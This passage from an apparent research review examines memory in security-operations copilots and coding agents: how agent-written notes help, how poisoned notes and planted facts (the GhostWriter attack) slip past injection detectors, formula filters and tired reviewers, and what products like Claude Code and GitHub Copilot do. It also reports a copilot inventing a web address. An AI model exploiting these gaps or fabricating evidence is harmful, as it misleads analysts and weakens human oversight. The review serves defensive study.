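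*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human guidance helps a model write rules that detect attacks. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.371 to 0.432 when it was given a recommended workflow, tips on tools and templates for common rules, which closed a third of the gap to GPT-5. The model became twice as good at matching attacks to known techniques but no better at running queries. Its standard error in the benchmark's main test was 0.029, so part of the gain could be chance. The paper did not test guidance that the model had written itself.

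### Triage at a real SOC

*REFINE* has the most relevant measurements, because its alerts and verdicts come from a large company's SOC. The alerts cover phishing, suspicious programs, theft of Windows credentials and traffic to attackers' servers. For each kind of alert, agents running DeepSeek-V3.2 learned from 100 that analysts had already judged, then triaged 150 later ones.

Three methods turned the earlier verdicts into written guidance. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a set of instructions and keeps promising versions. ACE adds rules to a growing playbook. *REFINE*'s own method also rewrites its guidance, but accepts a final version only if it escalates every threat among the 100 earlier alerts. The published accuracy figures for the four kinds of alert combine into these approximate totals:

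| Guidance | False alarms closed, out of 450 | Threats wrongly closed, out of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 265 | 18 |
| GEPA | 398 | 51 |
| ACE | 379 | 37 |
| REFINE | 301 | 12 |

Withholding the ACE playbook would have left analysts with 114 more false alarms, but the agent would have wrongly closed 19 fewer threats. Withholding *REFINE*'s guidance would have left them with 36 more false alarms and seven more missed threats. Whether withholding guidance would have helped or hurt therefore depended on how the software had selected it.

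Even with that selection, *REFINE*'s guidance caught every threat in the earlier set of alerts about suspicious programs but only 81% in the later set. ACE's detection rate fell from 99% to 58%. A SOC could still replay past alerts as part of its promotion step, since a person who only reads a rule might not notice which attacks it would miss. Length also makes review harder. The ACE playbooks ran to between 18,000 and 58,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with at most 7,600 for *REFINE*'s guidance.

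The experiment includes no comparison with human-written guidance, and it treats the analysts' decisions as correct, though some may be wrong. It also assumes that no attacker manipulated the alerts or verdicts. The benefits were therefore measured for an agent that learns from clean evidence labeled by analysts, whereas the backup note came from evidence that an attacker had influenced and no analyst had judged.

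### Why security notes have an unusual value

Much of the potential benefit of agent-written notes comes from alerts that recur. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes a SOC assistant, points out that even a harmless alert takes work because an analyst has to gather its context. A note explaining why the alert is harmless in that environment can save this work when the alert returns.

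Related work supports the idea that memory helps when problems recur. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an agent faced a stream of 200 faults in four computer applications and resolved them faster and more cheaply as it built up its own playbooks and fault detectors. The system in *Incident Memory* (2026) recommends steps based on past IT incidents, and it works best when the same incidents return and staff record them consistently. In both cases, nobody was trying to mislead the agent.

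*Memoir* (2026) applies the same idea to false alarms from vulnerability scanners for code. It stores the reasons that earlier warnings were false, along with rules for checking whether a reason applies to a new warning. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that this check was necessary, because without it the model could use an irrelevant memory to dismiss a real vulnerability.

A note can also go out of date quickly. Among *REFINE*'s later alerts about credential theft, 87.7% of the false alarms came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier set, such as newly installed security tools. The guidance correctly dismissed 87.5% of false alarms from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. The outdated guidance created extra work in this case, but an old note describing a retired server's transfers as harmless could hide an attack if the company reuses the server's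 name.

Missed attacks make some apparently helpful notes a bad bargain. In the *REFINE* totals, the ACE playbook closed an extra 25% of false alarms and an extra 12.5% of threats. If a SOC receives R false alarms for every threat, the playbook saves more than it costs only when:

cost of a missed threat < 2 × R × cost of handling a false alarm

With 100 false alarms per threat and five minutes to handle each one, the limit is 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, of an analyst's time. A serious intrusion is likely to cost far more than that.

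Models can close alerts too readily even without such notes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used a model to decide which alerts analysts should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose displayed evidence included an attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. The test did not involve memory, but it suggests that a SOC should be slower to promote notes that support closing alerts than notes that help an investigation.

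### The measured cost of four defences

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much memory defences harm an agent's performance when nobody is attacking. The study used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of everyday dialogue, and cut each to its first 150 turns. An agent stored facts from the conversations in Mem0 and then answered 255 questions. For 55 of these, the right response was to decline because the conversation did not contain an answer. Bhowmik ran each condition three times and kept the model, memory system and marking the same throughout.

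The sanitiser looked for known attack phrases, and the provenance check blocked anything that had not come from the user. An anomaly detector used a model to judge whether each turn looked suspicious before the agent stored facts from it. After the agent retrieved ten memories for a question, a reranker used the same model to judge whether to trust each one.

The false quarantine rate is the share of decisions on harmless content that withhold it:

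false quarantine rate = harmless items withheld / harmless items judged

The conversations contained no planted text, so every item withheld counts as a false alarm. The accuracy figures cover the 200 questions that had an answer.

| Defence | False quarantine rate | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanitiser | 0% | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0% | +0.8 | 0% |
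| Anomaly detector | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of retrieved memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of retrieved memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but the 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimates, so the experiment could have missed a drop of one or two points. Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gains as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes which facts the agent extracts from later ones. Random differences between stores were also large. Accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with the provenance check than without it, even though the check blocked nothing.

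A change of model can also cause part of a measured loss. An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the reranker, but the agent had used a different model to answer in that condition. The model change alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

Accuracy hid much of what the reranker withheld. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but each question involved ten of them. If the drops were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be:

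1 − (1 − 0.022)¹⁰ ≈ 20%

The actual figure was 14.9% of questions, because the drops were spread unevenly. The reranker evaluated a memory again each time a search returned it, and dropped each rejected memory 2.4 times on average.

In an audit of 50 cases where the reranker dropped a memory, the memory's content justified only two of the drops. Of the other 48 dropped memories, 26 were relevant to the question and 22 were unrelated. In three of the 26 relevant cases, the undefended agent answered correctly and the agent with the reranker did not. The reranker received neither the question nor the original turn. Bhowmik suggests supplying both but did not test this.

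Some defences have higher rates. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which a prompt-injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's completion of harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. *PerMIT*'s verifiers, described earlier, also rejected harmless requests much more often than the reranker did.

The study does not measure what is lost by using trust tiers. LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's, and the provenance check had nothing to block. In a strict tiered store, every new note starts in quarantine, so the false quarantine rate for harmless notes is 100% at first. The loss then depends on how many notes the SOC releases, how soon, and what the released notes still contain.

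Losing an entry may also matter less in everyday conversation than in security work. Most of the reranker's drops did not change an answer. In the backup case, however, the administrator's list was the only record that could have settled whether the transfer was approved, so losing it could have changed the outcome.

### Delay, rejection and lost detail

A note that eventually gets promoted still loses value while it waits. If the note is useful for L days and review takes D days, the share of its useful life that the wait uses up is:

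share lost = D / L (or everything, if D is greater than L)

Suppose a genuine backup sets off one false alarm a night, and each takes ten minutes to clear. Holding a note about the backup in a review queue for five days loses 50 minutes, or about 6% of the time the note could save over its 90-day life. But a note about a three-day workaround would be useless by the time it left the same queue. *Incident Memory* tracks how quickly different facts go out of date and warns that treating a temporary workaround as permanent would preserve it too long. A SOC could use the same distinction to decide which notes to review first.

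Delaying an agent's access to its notes may do the most harm when its memory is new. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, the agent added playbooks and fault detectors fastest during the early incidents, when it had little to draw on. But the agent could use its memory without waiting for review, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a delay.

Researchers have better measurements of what is lost when a useful note never leaves quarantine. Louck found that task completion fell by 19 points when no notes were promoted, which is a rough estimate of this loss. Karunanidhi's test is close to a worst case, because all the true evidence had the low-trust label. Bhowmik measured a narrower form of the loss, in which a filter wrongly withholds individual memories from an otherwise open store. None of these figures applies directly to a SOC, where the loss also depends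 on how many of the rejected notes were good.

When an analyst rewrites a note before promoting it, the new version may omit something useful. The evidence on this loss is only indirect. In *SkillsBench*, short and medium-length skill documents improved results by about 20 points, while the longest documents, used in five tasks, improved them by 0.7. The tasks also differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause, but the result is no evidence that shortening a note always makes it less useful.

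Dropping a condition from a note is riskier than shortening its wording. If an analyst restated the earlier lesson about disk alerts and the month-end export without the exception for delayed exports, the shorter note would be more dangerous than the original. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) guards against this by having the model record when each lesson applies, when it does not, and what happened after each key decision that showed it was necessary. A SOC could require the same fields in a restated entry. It could then measure what restating loses by running a copilot through the same past alerts twice, once with the original notes and once with the restated ones.

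## Studies of the people who review

A SOC that holds back notes until someone reviews them accepts delay and lost knowledge in exchange for a human check. The formal models assume that check is reliable. Researchers have studied it by watching analysts use AI output at work and by testing how often people notice an AI system's mistakes. Experts with easily checked evidence do better than anyone facing a long queue.

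### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The study closest to real SOC review is *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, from September 2026. Two doctoral students worked for about 14 months as first-tier analysts in a large university's SOC, alongside 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. While there, they built a copilot called the Companion. It reads a ticket, queries the logs and outside reputation services, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change anything, and an analyst has to close every ticket. For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, and six of them used it.

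The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports the analysts filed on 108 tickets:

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least some of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

Most analysts either took a draft almost whole or wrote their own report, but in 34 tickets they deleted the action that the Companion had recommended. They also closed as benign 26 of the 40 alerts that the Companion had called uncertain. Fifteen of those came from one rule, which flags a tunnelling service that students often run on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the Companion could not have learned it from any of its tools. One analyst asked where a web address came from and found that the Companion had made it up.

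Nearly all of the analysts' corrections made the draft verdicts less serious. Only two tickets ended with a more serious verdict, and the published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. Those verdicts may well have been right. But the backup note is also a claim that something is harmless, and the study contains no example of an analyst overturning such a claim.

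The three heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. From these times and from interviews, the researchers estimate that the Companion saved them 30–50% of their time. The estimate is rough because the SOC had no records of how long the work took by hand, so the researchers relied on the analysts' guesses. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion.

### Evidence that analysts can check quickly

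Analysts hardly used the Companion at first. It reported its lookup results as text, which they would not accept even though it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of the page behind each lookup and attach it to the draft. The language model could only write text, so analysts knew it had not invented the images.

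The Companion handled almost no tickets in its first four weeks, but 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four. After it began providing screenshots, 90% of the filed reports included at least some of them. However, the Companion's instructions and other things also changed during those months, and only three of the 108 tickets came before the screenshots. The study is therefore better evidence that analysts want proof they can check quickly than of how much difference the screenshots made.

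A screenshot shows only what a page displayed. In the backup case, a screenshot of the log would show the words "approved backup" as the attacker typed them, and could make the false note more convincing.

### What enters the ticket archive

Reuse does not measure correctness. Nobody independently reworked the 108 tickets, and the researchers note that the analysts could not be neutral judges because the drafts had influenced them.

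When an analyst accepts text an agent wrote, it also enters the ticket archive under the analyst's name. If a tiered store treats closed tickets as human-written, that text can reach the curated tier without promotion. The analyst who signed the ticket was deciding what to do about one alert and may not have meant to vouch for every sentence as a guide to later cases.

The archived version can also express more certainty than the draft. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the uncertainty the Companion had expressed. They may have had good reasons, such as knowing about the students' tunnels, but a later reader would not see the doubt or what resolved it. A SOC could reduce the problem by keeping each draft and having software compare it with the filed report, much as the researchers did. Any passage the analyst copied unchanged would then stay labelled as agent-written.

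### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A reviewer who approves the backup note makes an error of commission, while one who never asks where its claim came from, because the note doesn't mention a source, makes an error of omission.

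The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Catching a mistake in note review also takes extra work, because approving the backup note takes one click and checking it may take a phone call.

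Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real work, which included all four that found no bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the estimated chance of following it, based on a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

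These results do not show that analysts would catch 92% of false notes. People could check the advice on the easy items against what was in front of them, but nothing visible contradicts the backup note. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, also reports that findings conflict on whether time pressure worsens automation bias.

Reviewers can grow to trust a system that is usually right. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that analysts using an assistant called CyberAlly at first checked by hand every alert it suggested. As it proved accurate, they intervened only when they thought it necessary. Intervening less is a sensible use of their time if the errors are random, but an attacker can wait until the reviewers have relaxed. In the university SOC, one of the Companion's heaviest users said near the end, "I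 don't work tickets without the Companion."

None of these studies planted false notes and counted how many of them security analysts caught. The closest is a study by Kramer and colleagues, cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took them less effort and were more readable and consistent. This favours having analysts restate a note rather than approve its exact text, though it doesn't show how many errors the analysts would have missed.

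*Trusting the Tool* also lists two remedies that have worked in experiments. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it. People also rely less on AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. A review form could apply the second remedy by showing the log line, asking who approved the transfer, and displaying the copilot's note only after the reviewer answers.

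### Approval fatigue

A person who gets many similar requests may stop reading them. The best evidence of this approval fatigue comes from coding agents, which ask the user before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

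Anthropic also tested whether people would block dangerous commands. According to a blog post by Hyrax, the participants blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%, and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic used the comparison to support making automatic review the default in its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

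Smaller studies support the same conclusion. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. This is another reason to avoid the feature in Munirathinam's format that learns from a reviewer's past decisions.

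Poor information adds to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action, and the same applies to judging the backup note.

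Analysts can usually put off reviewing a note until they have time to think, whereas a developer who ignores a request to approve a command holds up their own work. But the same analysts also handle alerts, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that they process tens of thousands a day at operational scale. If they review notes at the end of the day, they will already be tired.

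### What happened when software output doubled

A copilot can write notes much faster than analysts can check them, and software teams already face a similar problem with code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

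The company reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra work with quick approvals. A SOC that doubled its copilot's notes without adding review time might also get more quick approvals but no more careful review.

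The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and harder-to-maintain code. They also studied only one company, which had no limit on AI spending. A SOC would have even less evidence of declining quality, because a false note may cause no visible trouble until an attack.

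### An invented queue of 1,000 notes

Suppose a copilot has written 1,000 notes, of which ten are poisoned. Reviewers catch 80% of the poisoned notes, wrongly reject 5% of the good ones, and spend three minutes on each. Then:

- poisoned notes promoted = 10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2
- good notes lost = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50
- time = 1,000 × 3 minutes = 50 hours

Review has cut the number of poisoned notes by four-fifths and has taken more than six hours for each one stopped. Only about one in seven rejected notes was poisoned, so colleagues who looked into the rejections would mostly find notes rejected by mistake. That could push the reviewers to approve more notes.

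An attacker may also need only one note to succeed. If the ten poisoned notes all serve the same attack and reviewers judge each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But a reviewer who catches one might look for the others, which would lower that chance considerably.

If the reviewers tired as much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, whose blocking rate fell from 17% to 5%, their catch rate would fall in the same proportion, from 80% to about 24%. The second row below shows the results if wrongful rejections also fell in that proportion and each review took only one minute.

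The last two rows are for a SOC that reviews only the notes that could support a consequential action and leaves the rest in quarantine. In both rows, 200 of the 1,000 notes are assumed to qualify, including eight of the ten poisoned ones. In the last row, reviewers spend ten minutes on each note and catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Review policy | Poisoned notes promoted | Good notes rejected | Good notes left in quarantine | Hours |
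| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notes, alert reviewers | 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All notes, tired reviewers | 7.6 | 15 | 0 | 17 |
| Consequential notes, 3 minutes each | 1.6 | 10 | 798 | 10 |
| Consequential notes, 10 minutes each | 0.4 | 10 | 798 | 33 |

A manager who could see only the hours and the rejected notes would think the tired reviewers did better, because the extra poisoned notes stay hidden. Reviewing fewer notes more carefully leaves 798 good notes in quarantine but does better on every other measure. How much that loss matters depends on what those notes contain, and it may be modest if agents can still read them within their own cases.

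The policy also depends on sorting notes correctly. The backup note looks like a routine fact about a server, and someone has to recognise that it could later be used to justify closing a theft alert. If the sorting fails, the note stays in quarantine and does no harm, as long as the action gate still requires a curated entry.

### Ways to reduce the work

Random sampling is a weak way to catch poisoned notes. Suppose the SOC reviews the 200 consequential notes and a random tenth of the other 800, and promotes the rest without review. Review takes 14 hours, but 3.4 poisoned notes get through on average, because the sample is unlikely to include either of the two poisoned notes outside the consequential group.

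Sampling is more useful for testing the reviewers. A SOC could slip known false notes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 16 out of 20, the true catch rate would probably lie between 58% and 92%. That range is wide, but it is better than assuming 80%, and a falling catch rate would reveal fatigue that the SOC's other figures don't show.

Expiry limits the length of the queue. If the copilot writes 50 notes a day and unreviewed notes lapse after 30 days, no more than 1,500 can be waiting. But expiry discards good and bad notes alike, and if the queue is always full, the team is rejecting much of the copilot's work without reading it.

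Reviewing notes in batches saves time when several depend on the same fact. One look at the administrator's list could settle 40 notes about nightly backups. If the 1,000 notes fell into 250 such groups and each group took six minutes, review would take 25 hours instead of 50. People may also pay more attention to a larger decision. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. That is plausible, but users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach. One hasty decision could admit a whole group, so the form should list each server and job separately.

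Requiring source evidence improves each check and can make it faster if software gathers the evidence. If the copilot must attach both the log line and the matching part of the administrator's list, the reviewer can see the missing entry immediately. If the reviewer has to find the list, three minutes will not be enough, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that many would skip the check.

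Coding tools have saved the most effort by limiting what an unapproved action can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code makes 84% fewer approval requests when commands can run freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage if it is set up correctly. Quarantine and an action gate could similarly limit what unreviewed notes can do, so that most never need a reviewer.

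### Having a model check notes first

A SOC could also let a language model decide which notes to admit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested this on office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. The attack, GhostWriter, puts false information in a message, such as a colleague's supposed new email address. Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four language models, undefended assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time. About 60% of attacks then changed what the assistant did.

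Ordinary injection detectors were little help. GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of planted messages phrased as orders, but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. The proposed defence, AM-Sentry, instead has a model assess each memory before the assistant saves it, under one of three policies. The results below are for the messages phrased as facts or requests:

| Policy | How it decides | Poisoned memories admitted |
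| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | The model says whether the memory looks useful | About 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini |
| Middle | The model gives four scores, which two formulas combine | 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini, 70–84% with Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Strict | The model scores seven items, and a second model looks for signs that an attacker misled the first | 15% on average with the three models above, 77% with Llama-3.1-8B |

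The middle policy has a flaw that matters for security notes. Its formulas are:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The software admits a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Origin runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. Type is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact, so a fact's vulnerability is always zero, whoever supplied it. The backup note is phrased as a fact, so the software would admit it even with a trust score of zero if the model rated its utility at 1.

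The strict policy rejects any memory that the model flags as able to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. This might block the backup note, but it might equally block a true note.

With both the strict policy and the screen on retrieved memories described earlier, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average against the three stronger models, and 20% succeeded against Llama. The combined defence did little harm to the assistants' ordinary work in a simulated five-day office week. The researchers chose the weights by intuition, and their attackers did not know about the defence, so they did not try to get around it.

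In the example of 1,000 notes, ten of which are poisoned, a check that admitted 15% of the poisoned notes would pass an average of 1.5 to the human reviewers. If the reviewers caught 80% of those, an average of 0.3 would reach the curated tier. This estimate assumes that people and models make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because a plausible sentence can fool both.

The check would barely reduce the reviewers' workload, though, because most notes are good and an accurate filter would pass them. Even if the model also wrongly rejected 5% of good notes, 942 would remain, and reviewing them would take 47 hours instead of 50. Large savings would require letting the model promote notes without a person. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions on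 critical security work.

A SOC that uses a model check should at least run it separately from the copilot. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, agents reviewed their own decisions on alerts within the same context. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. A separate judging agent, which received the proposed decision, a challenge to it and the evidence, corrected 31 and made no correct decisions wrong. The agents also tended to close alerts when their searches found nothing. But for the backup note, finding nothing in the administrator's list is the reason to reject it, so the instructions for a model check would have to state what an empty result means for each kind of claim.

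## What deployed systems and reported incidents show

Companies already sell agents that keep a memory, and their documentation shows which of these controls they have built, but not how well the controls work. Four products cover most of the range. Microsoft's triage agent, whose previewed lessons came up earlier, and the automated SOC analyst in Dropzone AI's *Context Memory* both learn from security analysts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, save notes while they work on software.

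| Product | What enters memory | Approval before use | How the agent uses an entry | How an entry leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's triage agent | Lessons from analysts' corrections, for reported emails only | The analyst previews and saves each lesson | As supporting evidence on similar emails | A security administrator rejects it |
| Dropzone AI | Facts that staff type in, import from other systems, or supply through their verdicts | None described for facts drawn from verdicts | As evidence, found by similarity | Staff remove it during periodic audits |
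| Claude Code | Notes the agent decides to save | None described | Reads an index of its notes at the start of each session | The user or the agent deletes it |
| GitHub Copilot | Facts about a repository that its agents decide to save | A permission prompt in at least some settings | After checking the code that the fact cites | The repository's owner deletes it, or it goes unused for 28 days |

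None of the four companies describes a separate tier where an agent's notes wait for review.

### Security copilots that learn from corrections

Microsoft's triage agent learns only from analysts' corrections. Microsoft describes no way for the agent to save notes on its own investigations, so the false backup note could have entered this memory only if an analyst had taught it to the agent. Analysts who change a verdict can record the reason for audit purposes without teaching the agent. If they choose to teach it, the software checks that their explanation is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback.

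Anyone with at least the agent's own access rights can add a lesson, but only a security administrator can reject one. An intruder who takes over an analyst's account may therefore be able to add bad lessons, though not delete good ones. If an analyst saves a false lesson, a later correct lesson that contradicts it fails the conflict check until an administrator rejects the false one or the analyst rewords the correct one.

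For each lesson, authorised staff can see the analyst's explanation, the agent's version of it, the author, the date and the original alert. That covers much of the record described earlier, but Microsoft mentions no expiry date and doesn't say whether the explanation of a later verdict names the lessons that influenced it. If a company removes the agent, the software deletes all the feedback but keeps the history of triaged incidents. An investigator could then find a wrongly closed alert but not the lesson that led to the error.

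Microsoft warns against sweeping feedback, such as a claim that mass internal emails with attachments are phishing, because the agent may then flag too many emails. SED's rule was too broad in the same way. The preview lets an analyst read the lesson, but Microsoft doesn't describe any way to test it on past emails.

The company's other security agents have looser controls. According to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, users with the Owner or Contributor role can submit feedback to an agent's memory and reject it later. The instructions include no preview step. Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents* explains that the agent then considers the feedback on every later run until someone removes it.

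Dropzone AI's memory mixes human-written and agent-written text. When an analyst confirms that an alert is malicious, or changes a verdict in either direction, the agent condenses the analyst's notes into new facts. The analyst has made the judgement but may never see the sentence that the agent stores. The listed triggers don't include agreeing with a benign verdict, which is sensible because an analyst who agrees that an alert is harmless has little reason to look closely.

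Many of the facts that Dropzone AI recommends storing are approvals, such as "Emily Eaton is approved to run `certutil.exe`", a Windows certificate tool that attackers also misuse. This fact is useful when Emily is using her account but dangerous once somebody has stolen it. Dropzone AI tells customers to treat memory as evidence and to put decision logic in a separate feature called Custom Strategies. For instance, a company may generally allow a VPN provider, but a particular use of it can still be suspicious. This guidance resembles Hu and colleagues' Evidence level, but Dropzone AI describes no gate that would enforce it.

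The similarity search can also lead the agent to apply a fact too widely. Dropzone AI gives the example of a note that the engineering team is based in North America, which might affect how the agent judges an IT administrator's login from Paris. A scope field limiting the note to engineers would prevent this.

Agent-written text can also enter human-curated knowledge less obviously, through imported tickets. According to Dropzone AI's *Context Knowledge Base*, the product reads a team's past tickets and learns approved tools and known exceptions from them. If analysts had filed a copilot's text in those tickets, as they did in the university SOC, the import would turn it into the team's own knowledge. Dropzone AI says it shows the source of each piece of context, but a link to a closed ticket would not show the next analyst which sentences a person wrote.

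### Notes kept by coding agents

In Claude Code, people write instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its notes in a separate memory folder for each project. The software loads the instructions and the first part of the notes' index at the start of every session. Anthropic describes both as context, not enforced configuration. The separation therefore helps people tell who wrote what, but it gives the human-written text no formal priority. Anthropic doesn't say which should prevail if a note contradicts an instruction. For limits that must hold whatever the model does, it points users to hooks, which are commands that the software runs at fixed points and that can serve as action gates by blocking an action.

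The agent saves notes by default in local sessions. The interface shows messages such as "Saved 2 memories", but the user has to open the folder to read the notes. Each note records when the agent last changed it, but none expires. A team shares its CLAUDE.md files through the code repository, whereas the notes stay on one machine, so a false note doesn't automatically reach colleagues.

Anthropic also designed Claude Code to save only what it cannot work out from the code, such as the user's corrections, deadlines and decisions. These are probably the most valuable notes because the agent cannot recover them by reading files, but that also makes them hard to check later.

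Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, comes closer to promotion. It suggests things to remember from what users tell it in chat, and the user edits, saves or dismisses each suggestion. Suggestions can evidently pile up, because Cognition's *Scheduled Knowledge Maintenance* explains how to have Devin work through the backlog every Monday, with a person reviewing its proposals. Devin also automatically imports certain instruction files from the code repository, including CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can get such a file into the repository can add to Devin's knowledge without a user approving the entry in Devin.

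### Rechecking the evidence at the time of use

GitHub Copilot's agents store facts about a repository without waiting for a reviewer. They save each fact with citations to the lines of code that support it, and check those lines again before using the fact. In GitHub (2026), the engineer Tiferet Gazit gives the example of a version number that has to match in three files. An agent that notices this while reviewing a change saves the rule, the three locations and a reason. If a developer later updates only one of the files, another agent can point out the other two.

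When a session begins, the software copies the repository's most recent memories into the prompt and tells the agent to read the cited lines before relying on them. The agent should store a corrected version of any memory the code contradicts and save again any memory the code supports, which renews its date. GitHub had considered a central service to remove outdated and conflicting entries, but judged it too complex and expensive. Checking a citation takes only a few read operations and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

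GitHub compared real developers' work with and without memory:

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent's proposed changes that developers merged | 83% | 90% |
| Positive feedback on the review agent's comments | 75% | 77% |

Both differences were highly significant (p < 0.00001). GitHub sells Copilot and ran the test itself, and it doesn't report how many developers took part. The test compared memory with no memory, so it didn't isolate the effect of rechecking. Developers may also merge changes that contain mistakes. Still, this is a rare measurement of agent-written memory in everyday use, and it provides some evidence that withholding such notes has a downside.

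GitHub also planted false memories in test repositories. The memories contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. GitHub reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every case, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. These were the easiest false memories for the check to catch. A harder test would use memories that cite a real line, written by an attacker to support the false claim.

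According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses only validated facts. In Gazit's account, however, the validation is an instruction in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow. The documented rules also allow only users with write access to the repository to trigger a new fact, but Copilot may draw that fact from material someone else wrote. For example, a maintainer might ask Copilot to review an outsider's proposed change, which contains untrusted code. Validating the fact later reduces the risk, because a fact drawn from an unmerged change should fail when the agent compares it with the current code.

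GitHub has given Copilot users more memory and somewhat more control over it. In March, it turned Copilot Memory on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026), while administrators still decide for organisations. Since May, the permission prompt for saving a memory has shown users whether the entry will be private or visible to everyone who contributes to the repository (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026).

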